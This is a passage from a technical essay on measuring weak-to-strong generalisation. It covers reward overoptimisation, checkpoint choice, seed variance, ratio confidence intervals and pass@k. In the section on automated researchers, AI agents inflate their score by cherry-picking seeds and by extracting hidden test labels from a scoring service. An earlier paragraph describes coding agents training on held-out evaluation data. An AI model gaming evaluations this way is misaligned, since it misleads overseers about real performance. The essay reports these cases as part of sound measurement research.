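where R(0) is 0 because Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged 0. The constant α sets the early gains, and β determines how quickly the weak reward's mistakes erode them. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d.

Suppose that α = 1, β = 0.3, the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 5.

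| d | KL (nats) | Gold score | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 | 0.52 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 0.62 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.81 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 900 | −0.61 | −0.12 |

A single PGR can't show whether a policy is before or after its peak. This policy has a PGR of 0.52 at d = 5 and again at about d = 16.8, but more training would improve it at the first point and worsen it at the second.

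Small changes in β can have a large effect on the peak. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower β, while α stayed nearly constant. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1 and raises the highest PGR from 0.62 to 1.00, but at d = 2 it raises PGR only from 0.32 to 0.33. Two weak rewards can therefore look equally good in short runs even when one of them would support much more training.

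Replacing the reward model during training should also help. If k reward models each cover an equal share of the distance and α and β stay the same, the formula gains a term, βd log k. With two reward models, PGR at d = 5 would be 0.73 instead of 0.52. Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it, and they expect it to fail when k is large. The basic curve also fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The curve describes chat models that give single answers, so an agent's gold score may follow a different one.

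### The same pattern in recent experiments

Classifiers show a similar decline. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited weakly labelled data should copy its supervisor exactly, which would give a PGR of 0. *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a theoretical study from 2025, proves that a student can outperform its supervisor if training stops early. In the study's experiments, the student's accuracy often declined after this early phase and then levelled off at about the supervisor's accuracy or below it.

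The decline can be large with a learned judge. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies by online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and the judge picks the better one. With one of the judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, the policy's gold rating fell from 802.8 at step 320 to 501.5 at step 460, while its rating by its own judge rose from 1,808.3 to 1,971.5. The two ratings come from separate sets of comparisons, so only the directions in which they moved can be compared.

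The study includes no policy trained on the gold evaluator's verdicts, so PGR is unknown. If the gap between floor and ceiling were 1,000 points, the decline would have lowered PGR by 0.30 in 140 steps.

In Yang and colleagues' medical runs without dropout, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. If the judge were only too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together. The decline was steeper on science questions, where the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

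The gold score can fall even when the weak reward does not rise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes an agent that searched for answers to questions and was rewarded by F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

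### How far a weak reward can take a policy

How much training a reward model can support also depends on how much data it learned from. Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and K is the KL divergence allowed.

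The derivation uses a simplified model in which gold rewards follow a normal distribution. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M outputs and provides no information about others. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so the data limit the gain to about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. Separately, a policy with a KL divergence of K from the initial policy can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller limit applies, and the two are equal when K is about log 2M.

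With 600 comparisons, log 2M is about 7 nats and the gain is at most 3.8 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, these rise to about 13 nats and 5.2 standard deviations. Increasing the data 500-fold therefore raises the limit on the gain by less than 40%. These figures assume that every output could answer every prompt, and the limits are lower otherwise. A policy that moves much further than log 2M gains nothing more from the data and may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

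In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, the best achievable gold score closely followed the predicted dependence on M (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. These experiments selected or reweighted outputs of a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the KL budgets are at most a rough guide for agents.

### Which checkpoint should count?

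The science runs of Yang and colleagues show how much the stopping rule matters. The gold scores in the table are theirs, but the PGRs assume a floor of 30 and a ceiling of 80, both invented for illustration.

| Checkpoint | Gold score, full criteria | PGR | Gold score, 50% dropout | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best by gold score | 67.5 | 0.75 | 69.8 | 0.80 |
| Average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 0.41 | 57.4 | 0.55 |
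| Step 600 | 46.0 | 0.32 | 53.4 | 0.47 |

Dropout raises PGR by only 0.05 at the best checkpoint but by 0.15 at step 600, because it mainly slows the decline after the peak.

**Equal steps.** Stopping every run after the same number of steps is simple and requires no gold scores, but some rewards train a policy faster than others, so one run may stop before its peak and another long after it. A single step can also be unrepresentative. Raychev and colleagues compared a reasoning judge they had trained to an off-the-shelf one. At step 450, the policy with the trained judge had a gold rating of 577.1, and the policy with the off-the-shelf judge had 414.3. Ten steps later, the policy with the off-the-shelf judge was ahead, with 542.3 to the other's 501.5. Averaging over a window fixed in advance, as Yang and colleagues did, makes such reversals less likely.

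**Equal KL divergence** compares policies that have moved equally far from the initial policy. It worked well across model sizes in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. It does not work across training methods, because PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A policy can also move far from the initial policy by changing its phrasing, without getting better or worse at the task. And if two reward models were trained on very different amounts of data, a KL limit that suits one will be too low or too high for the other.

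Choosing the checkpoint with the best gold score gives the highest PGR, but it leaks gold information into the result. It raises PGR most for methods that deteriorate most after their peak. For large gaps between supervisor and student, Burns and colleagues found that stopping by correct labels instead of weak ones added about 15 percentage points to PGR with plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 with their confidence loss. In the story-writing experiments, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 rating points between their peak and final checkpoints, while those trained with judges that answered directly lost 60.

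Measurement noise inflates the result further. If 47 checkpoints were equally good and their measured scores differed only by independent noise, the highest score would be on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the true value. Choosing the checkpoint on half of the gold tasks and scoring it on the other half removes this inflation. The choice still depends on gold information, so the result is best reported as an upper limit on what the weak reward could have achieved with ideal stopping.

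**Best checkpoint by weak score.** A developer with only weak supervision could use this rule, so it is the fairest basis for a headline PGR. But it can choose a poor checkpoint. If the weak reward keeps rising throughout the run in the example with β = 0.3, the rule selects the last checkpoint, and PGR is 0.41 at d = 20 instead of 0.62 at the peak. That loss is a real effect of the weak supervision. For the search agent with the flat F1 reward, the weak score would hardly have distinguished between checkpoints. A developer may do better by finding a good stopping step on older tasks with known answers and applying it unchanged to the new ones.

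Scoring every saved checkpoint with the gold evaluator takes more evaluations, but it gives a curve of the ratio over training and shows whether the policy was still improving, had levelled off or was getting worse. The ceiling should stay fixed at the score of a fully trained gold run, because using the score of an undertrained one would inflate the early ratios. For the example, a paper could plot the curve and report "0.41 at the checkpoint with the highest weak reward, 0.62 at the best checkpoint by gold score".

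## How much does variation between training runs blur the ratio?

With five training runs per policy, a PGR of 0.60 can have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1, so the weak reward may have recovered a quarter of the gap or nearly all of it. The interval is this wide because runs that differ only in their seed end with different scores, and PGR divides one uncertain difference by another.

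### Where the noise comes from

Training with a new seed leads to a different policy. Even rerunning with the same seed may not reproduce a policy, because graphics processors and software libraries add randomness that the seed doesn't control.

Evaluation adds more noise. The same policy can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and a different but equally suitable set of test tasks might be easier or harder. The weak supervisor is also often a trained model, and retraining it with a new seed would lead it to make different mistakes.

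More test episodes can't reduce the variation that comes from training the policy or the judge. Suppose the true scores of policies from different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.075, and each policy succeeds in about half of its episodes. With 100 test episodes, chance in the evaluation adds a standard deviation of 0.05, for a total of √(0.075² + 0.05²) = 0.090. Using 10,000 episodes lowers the total only to 0.075, while averaging five training runs with 100 episodes each lowers it to 0.040.

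Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these components separately. The study trained two kinds of small network to find and pick up a red ball in a grid world, with 30 seeds for each kind, and tested every policy repeatedly on the same 64 maps. The variance of an average score is

seed variance / S + seed-by-task variance / (S × T) + evaluation variance / (S × T × R) + task variance / T

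where S is the number of seeds, T the number of test tasks and R the number of attempts at each task. The seed-by-task variance reflects that some runs happen to do well on particular tasks. Only additional seeds reduce the first term. The last term matters for claims about new tasks, but it cancels when two policies face the same tasks. In PGR it cancels if a harder set of tasks lowers all three scores equally, but not if it also narrows the gap.

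Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between runs for one kind of network and 37% for the other. Detecting a 5-point difference in success rate between the two kinds would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per run, and three evaluations per run would only reduce that to 36. Repeated evaluations help a great deal when the measure is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had learned the task, because evaluation noise made up 76% of that verdict's variance.

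The judge's seed also adds variation, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the scores of policies trained with the same judge have a standard deviation of 0.09, and the average scores for judges trained with different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.05. Five policy runs then give a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.09²/5) = 0.064 if they share one judge, or √((0.05² + 0.09²)/5) = 0.046 if each uses a different judge. With a single judge, training more policies can't reduce the standard error below 0.05. Variation between judges matters for conclusions about a type of judge, but not for conclusions about one particular judge that a developer plans to use.

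The training data can cause similar variation. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a computer-use agent on corrections from a more capable model and varied the training data sample separately from the seed. In the hardest of three settings, the data sample accounted for 48% of the variance. The seed accounted for at most 10% in any setting, and much of the rest came from differences between nominally identical runs. Running five seeds on one fixed set of weak labels would have missed a large part of this variation.

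### The standard error of PGR

The effect on PGR follows from how it responds to a small change in each score. Raising the weak-trained score by a small amount e raises PGR by e/gap, where the gap is the ceiling score minus the floor. Raising the ceiling score by e lowers PGR by PGR × e/gap, and raising the floor by e lowers it by (1 − PGR) × e/gap. If the errors in the three scores are independent, their squared effects add up:

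variance of PGR ≈ (s² of weak-trained + PGR² × s² of ceiling + (1 − PGR)² × s² of floor) / gap²

where s is the standard error of each average score.

Suppose the floor is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.02, the weak-trained score is 0.45 with a standard error of 0.04, and the ceiling score is 0.55, also with a standard error of 0.04. The gap is 0.25 and PGR is 0.60. The variance is

(0.0016 + 0.36 × 0.0016 + 0.16 × 0.0004) / 0.0625 = 0.036

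so the standard error is 0.19. The 95% interval is 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.19, or about 0.23 to 0.97.

If each standard error came from five seeds, even this interval is too narrow, because five runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary. Using Student's t-distribution, which allows for this, widens the interval to about 0.15 to 1.05.

The ratio's standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of seeds. Reducing it from 0.19 to 0.05 therefore takes (0.19/0.05)² ≈ 14 times as many seeds, or about 72 per policy, assuming the floor's standard error shrinks too. If the floor is an untrained initial policy, it has no training seed, so reducing its standard error takes more test episodes instead. If the floor's standard error stayed at 0.02, the other two policies would need about 118 seeds each.

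In the example, the weak-trained score contributes 71% of the variance in the PGR, the ceiling 26% and the floor 3%. When the PGR is near 1, the ceiling's error matters as much as the weak-trained score's. An experimenter who trains ten policies with weak supervision but only one ceiling policy will therefore get an imprecise PGR when recovery looks best.

Some papers treat the reference scores as exact, as in human-normalised Atari scores. Doing so here would give a standard error of 0.04/0.25 = 0.16 instead of 0.19. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide to confidence intervals for ratios, calls this the zero-variance method and advises against it.

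Comparing two weak rewards is simpler. If both have the same floor and ceiling, the one with the higher weak-trained score has the higher PGR, so the experimenter can test the difference between the two scores directly. Errors in the floor and ceiling affect how large the difference in PGR looks, but not which reward scores higher.

### How much trained policies vary

The concern about seeds comes from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016), even though both groups used the same method.

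Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples of those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Most published comparisons on these games used three to five runs, but reliably estimating the usual summary, the median score across games, took closer to 50 to 100. Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting intervals instead of single numbers.

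For language models, evaluation noise alone can be large. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine fixed models with 20 sampling seeds each in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). The standard deviation of scores across seeds was 5 to 15 percentage points, and was largest on competition mathematics tests of 30 or 40 problems. Many published gains from reinforcement learning were within that range. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on these small tests.

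Agents' scores vary less between runs on larger benchmarks, but still enough to obscure small improvements. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs for each of twelve combinations of model, software and sampling temperature. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which in theory removes all chance from the model's choices. Two runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, and a small difference in wording could lead to a different search command and eventually a different result. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

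Those two studies evaluated models that had already finished training. There is less evidence from repeated training runs, and it usually comes from three seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, final scores had standard deviations of up to 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *DAGent* (2026) found standard deviations below 1.6 points for agents that research questions online.

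Even small variation between runs can make PGR imprecise when the gap is also small. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. Their average scores on the main benchmarks ranged from 20.2% to 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, while reinforcement learning had raised the score by about 5 points. Suppose an experimenter used such a run as the ceiling, with a gap of 5 points, and a single weak-trained run had a PGR of 0.60. If both runs had the same standard deviation, the standard error of PGR would be √(0.8² + 0.36 × 0.8²)/5 = 0.19, even with a perfectly known floor. PGR is as imprecise here as in the example with much noisier scores because the gap is much smaller.

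Some training methods also fail outright on some runs. Sahu and Pandey trained their agent to click a filter it kept overlooking on a job-search site. In five runs, it clicked the filter in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test situations, compared with 5% before training. With 5% as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, the ratios would be 0.80, 0.20, 0.85, −0.05 and 0.75. No run came close to the average of 0.51, so reporting every run is more informative here than a mean with a standard error. In contrast, training the agent to stop once it had completed an order succeeded almost every time (97 ± 6%).

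### When the gap is small

The variance formula treats PGR as if it changed in proportion to each error. This approximation works when the gap is large compared with its standard error, which is √(0.04² + 0.02²) = 0.045 in the example. When the gap is small, an error can reverse the gap's sign or shrink it to almost zero, which makes PGR very large. Franz advises using the approximation only when the denominator is at least three standard errors from zero, which means a gap of about 0.13 here.

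Fieller's method, from the 1940s, avoids the problem by never dividing. For a candidate value r, it calculates

weak-trained score − r × ceiling score − (1 − r) × floor

If r is the true PGR, then weak-trained − r × ceiling − (1 − r) × floor is zero apart from noise, and its standard error is √(s² of weak-trained + r² × s² of ceiling + (1 − r)² × s² of floor). The 95% confidence set contains every r for which this expression is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

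The table keeps PGR at 0.60 and the standard errors as before, but moves the weak-trained and ceiling scores closer to the floor.

| Gap | Interval from the variance formula | Fieller interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.97 | 0.26 to 1.06 |
| 0.15 | −0.02 to 1.22 | 0.02 to 1.60 |
| 0.10 | −0.33 to 1.53 | −0.41 to 4.27 |
| 0.08 | −0.56 to 1.76 | every value |

With a gap of 0.08, the data are compatible with any PGR, because the gap is not significantly different from zero. The formula still gives a finite interval, which is misleading. Fieller's method can also give two separate ranges. If the gap is 0.08 and the weak-trained score is 0.42, the set contains every value above 0.40 and every value below about −13, because the weak-trained policy is clearly better than the floor but the ceiling might be slightly above or below the floor.

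Franz cites a proof that when the denominator may be near zero, the actual coverage of any method that always gives finite intervals can be arbitrarily far from its stated confidence level. Leaving out the experiments with infinite intervals and reporting only the rest causes the same problem. For an experiment with an infinite interval, it is better to report the three scores and state that the experiment could not measure the gap.

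Bootstrapping is a popular alternative that doesn't assume normally distributed scores. The experimenter draws five runs at random from the five weak-trained runs, with repeats allowed, does the same for the ceiling runs, and calculates PGR. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method works well when the gap is large. When the gap is small, some draws have a gap near zero and produce huge positive or negative ratios. The interval is still always finite, so the same proof applies. Franz recommends a variant that bootstraps the test statistic in Fieller's method instead of the ratio.

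Bootstrapping can't make up for a lack of seeds either. With three runs, one resample in nine consists of the same run three times, and the bootstrap standard error is too small by nearly a fifth on average. Agarwal and colleagues also found that intervals from three runs were too narrow. Three runs may also happen to agree, which narrows the interval further. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the intervals for two tasks were wider with 20 seeds than with three.

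### When pairing runs by seed helps

An experimenter can train the weak-trained and ceiling policies in pairs, with the same seed for both runs in a pair. If a seed that is lucky for one is also lucky for the other, part of the noise cancels. The numerator of the variance formula then loses the term

2 × PGR × covariance of the weak-trained and ceiling scores

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the standard error of PGR from 0.19 to 0.14. It would also reduce the number of seeds needed for a standard error of 0.05 from 72 to about 41. A negative correlation would make PGR less precise.

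Whether runs with the same seed are correlated depends on what the seed controls. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained language models on mathematics with two related algorithms and three shared seeds. For the smaller model, each algorithm's scores had a standard deviation of about half a point, but the differences between the two algorithms on the same seed were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Those differences had a standard deviation of 0.17 points, compared with about 0.76 if the runs had been independent. Three pairs are too few to measure the correlation well, but pairing clearly seems to have helped.

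Pairing runs by seed did not help with Reveron-Fonseca's agents. Their success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, and the published interval implies a standard deviation of about 12 points for the paired differences, which is what independent runs would give. The two networks had different structures, so the same seed did not give them the same starting weights. Weak-trained and ceiling runs do start from the same initial policy, but different rewards soon lead them to try different actions. The experimenter should therefore measure the correlation between paired runs in a pilot study rather than assume it.

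Pairing by test task is a safer choice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of the problems, with one answer per problem, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired analysis. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to 2–4 points. For PGR, pairing means testing all three policies on the same tasks and, when bootstrapping over tasks, drawing the same tasks for all three.

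### Averaging over several tasks

An experimenter can average the scores of several tasks and then calculate PGR, or calculate a PGR for each task and average those. The choice affects both the noise in the result and the weight of each task.

Suppose three tasks have true gaps of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, and the true PGR is 0.60 on each. The experimenter measures everything correctly except the third task's ceiling, which comes out 0.04 too low.

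| Task | Weak-trained minus floor | Measured gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.00 |

The average of the three PGRs is 1.40, while the ratio of the averages is 0.36/0.56 = 0.64. If the last ceiling had come out 0.06 too low, its gap would be −0.01, the average of the PGRs would be −0.60, and the ratio of the averages would be 0.67.

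Within a task, it is also better to average the scores over all seeds before dividing than to calculate a PGR for each pair of runs and average the results. The gap for a single pair is noisier than the gap between the averages, so dividing by it produces extreme ratios more often. Franz found in simulations that averaging ratios can give a biased estimate, and that a larger sample can make the confidence intervals less accurate, because they shrink around the wrong value.

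Across tasks, the ratio of averages is more stable, but it makes sense only if the tasks have comparable reward scales. Otherwise, one option is the interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend for normalised scores. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This limits the influence of tasks with tiny gaps, but it can hide a few tasks on which the weak reward did serious damage, so the individual results should be reported too. The experimenter can get an interval by bootstrapping the runs within each task.

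### The bias from reporting the best seed

The errors described so far are as likely to raise PGR as to lower it, but choosing the best of several runs always raises it. With five seeds and a standard error of 0.04, single runs in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.09. If their scores are normally distributed, the best of five weak-trained runs will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, at about 0.55, which is the ceiling policy's average score.

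| Seeds tried | Average score of the best weak-trained run | PGR with the average ceiling run | PGR with the best ceiling run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 1.15 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 1.27 | 0.76 |

Weak supervision that really recovers 60% of the gap therefore appears to recover all of it. Choosing the best ceiling run as well reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

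Part of the best run's lead is real, because some seeds produce better policies. With the earlier figures of 0.075 for training variation and 0.05 for evaluation noise, about 69% of that lead would remain in a new test, and PGR would fall from 1.02 to about 0.89. But a developer with only weak supervision could not have identified that run, just as they could not have picked the best checkpoint by gold score.

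Selecting the best training runs is a long-standing practice. Henderson and colleagues criticised papers that reported only the top few of several runs, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions that several known codebases included a search for the best seed.

The highest-scoring run may be one that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 identical runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. Ten of the 312 final programs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scorers. Excluding all ten lowers the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

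Trying several times can still be sensible. In the same study, the best rule-abiding program from three attempts was reliably better than the program from a single attempt. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the best program on data the agents were allowed to use, and measured the improvement on flights the agents never saw. A weak-to-strong experiment can do the same if it selects runs by weak reward. The PGR then applies to the whole procedure, including the selection, so the experimenter has to repeat all of it to find out how much the PGR varies.

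### Automated researchers and the scoring service

Seed selection can arise without anyone planning it, as it did with the AI agents of Wen and colleagues, which raised PGR to 0.97 from the human researchers' 0.23. The agents worked only on classification tasks, but their methods for inflating PGR would also work for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

The weak supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed and tested training methods for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. They could not see the correct test labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR.

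This let the agents pick the luckiest seed and, in an extreme case, repeat the process from there. Each round used gold information and could add to the bias from the last. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, used to make choices during development. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. With higher limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks.

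The agents also extracted labels directly. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the higher PGR revealed the correct label. With 1,000 test examples and a gap of 10 percentage points, one answer changes PGR by 0.01, which is easy to see in an exact score. In an environment with noisy episodes, an agent would have to repeat the comparison many times, but it could still learn which of two policies earned more gold reward.

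Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that cheated in these ways. The 0.97 is still the best result of a long search on one test set, so it is probably biased upward. The best method's results on mathematics and coding (0.94 and 0.47) are better evidence, although the team could still tune the method's settings on those tasks. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding.

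One of the strongest methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trained 16 models with different seeds and combined their predictions. This is a legitimate use of seeds because it reduces seed noise without using any correct labels. For a fair comparison, the ceiling should also combine 16 models, since combining models often improves accuracy whatever labels they learned from.

Another method gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect the gain was small because they used a simple way of eliciting the model's own judgements. The result doesn't show that the method recovers nothing on a production model. The team reports neither the gap nor a PGR for this test, and half a point would be a PGR of 0.25 if the gap were 2 points but 0.05 if it were 10.

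## How can latent skill be told from newly learned behaviour?

A PGR of 0.60 may mean that weak supervision brought out most of a skill the strong model already had, or that it taught the model much of a skill it lacked. The original argument for weak-to-strong training relies on bringing out existing skill, so it covers only the first case, but reinforcement learning may also teach new skills.

Whether a skill was latent or newly learned affects how far a result carries over to other tasks. Suppose a judge accepts every successful attempt and wrongly accepts 5% of failed ones. If the initial policy succeeds in one attempt in four, 87% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 2% are, and a judge that makes the same mistakes consistently will mainly reinforce failures. The same judge could then produce a high PGR on tasks the model can almost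 do and a low one on tasks it still has to learn.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual test is to let the untrained model try many times, since a skill that it has but rarely shows should turn up in some of the attempts. The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

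The evaluator doesn't know p, and inserting the observed success rate gives a result that is too low on average. Most studies therefore use an estimator from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The evaluator makes n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the successes c, and calculates

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With two successes in 10 attempts, for example, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. Inserting the observed rate of 0.2 in the first formula gives 0.49. The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. When k equals n, it gives 1 for every task the model solved at least once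 and 0 for the rest.

If training only makes existing successes more frequent, the trained model will be ahead with one attempt per task (k = 1), but the untrained model should catch up as the number of attempts, k, grows. If training adds new skills, the trained model should stay ahead.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the first pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were better at small k, in one case by nearly 30%, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models' range of solutions limited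 what this kind of training could achieve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did widen the range of problems it could solve.

A trained model can fall behind its base model at large k because training may improve performance on some problems at the expense of others, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 40% of attempts and another in 5%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 more than doubles, from 0.23 to 0.48, while average pass@64 falls from 0.98 to 0.50.

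Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next word, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they gave the model from before reinforcement learning 64 tries at each problem, it solved all 29.

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
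|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k of the untrained model | 0.235 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The model already solved these problems in almost a quarter of its attempts, so the result provides little evidence about harder problems.

Some of what training adds is formatting rather than reasoning. Another small model in the study earned a reward only if its answer was correct and in the required format. A short training run raised its success rate from 5.0% to 17.5%, but its accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Du and colleagues produced much the same improvement without training by strengthening a few of the untrained model's internal signals for things like paragraph breaks and answer markers. Much longer training did improve the reasoning, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. A PGR computed from scores that depend on format would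 credit a weak reward for teaching the model where to write its answer.

### Agents that search for information

Yue and colleagues studied models that answer a single prompt, and they suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might produce different results. An agent receives new information as it works and can use it to choose its next step.

*KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks on agents that search document collections, presents evidence that reinforcement learning taught new skills. In one task, the agent writes a report from biomedical papers and is scored on how many of the required facts it includes. After three rounds of training, the best of two attempts by the trained agent scored higher on average than the best of 16 by the base model. A second agent learned to identify a person or thing from a long list of clues. Before training it, the developers removed the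 questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts from the training set. The trained agent solved 37.2% of these at least once.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, 16 attempts are few, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. Second, the 37.2% comes from comparing one batch of attempts by each model, and a second batch from the base model would also have solved some of the questions its first batch missed. If the base model's success rate on a question is 5%, it fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time. Without a second batch as a control, we can't tell how much of the 37.2% is due to training.

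Another experiment in the report shows that most of the second agent's gain came from better summaries of its own search history. When that history becomes too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from there. Accuracy was 0.44 when the base model did both the searching and the summarising, and 0.57 when the trained model did both. Using the trained model only for the summaries gave 0.54, while using it only for the searching gave 0.46. Ordinary text gives a model little chance to practise writing such summaries.

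### The PASS@(k,T) study

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of this question for agents in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. They added a limit on tool use to pass@k. Their metric, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when the agent may use its tools at most T times per attempt. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k. Increasing k and T separately shows whether more attempts or more tool use helps.

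Zhai and colleagues used 300 test problems: 100 mathematics problems, 100 comparison questions and 100 chained questions. The agent had to solve the mathematics problems without tools. The comparison questions were about two named things, which the agent could look up separately. For the chained questions, the agent had to find one fact before it could search for the next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it first had to find out who the director was. For each comparison or chained question, the search tool covered 10 paragraphs, two of which contained the relevant facts.

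They compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

1. The base agent received instructions for using the search tool but no further training.
2. The supervised agent learned to imitate 200 expert searches, half of them for comparison questions and half for chained ones.
3. The reinforcement-trained agent practised on the same 200 questions with GRPO and earned a reward only for an exactly correct answer.

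Each agent then attempted every test problem 64 times at each of several limits on T. The table shows how many problems each agent solved at least once, with up to five searches allowed if it had the tool.

| Problems (100 of each) | Base | Supervised | Reinforcement-trained | Gained over base by reinforcement learning | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
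| Chained questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On chained questions, the reinforcement-trained agent did slightly worse than the base agent with a single attempt (0.335 against 0.363). It moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead grew until, at 64 attempts, it scored 0.81 against 0.77. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had taught the agent to solve problems it previously could not solve.

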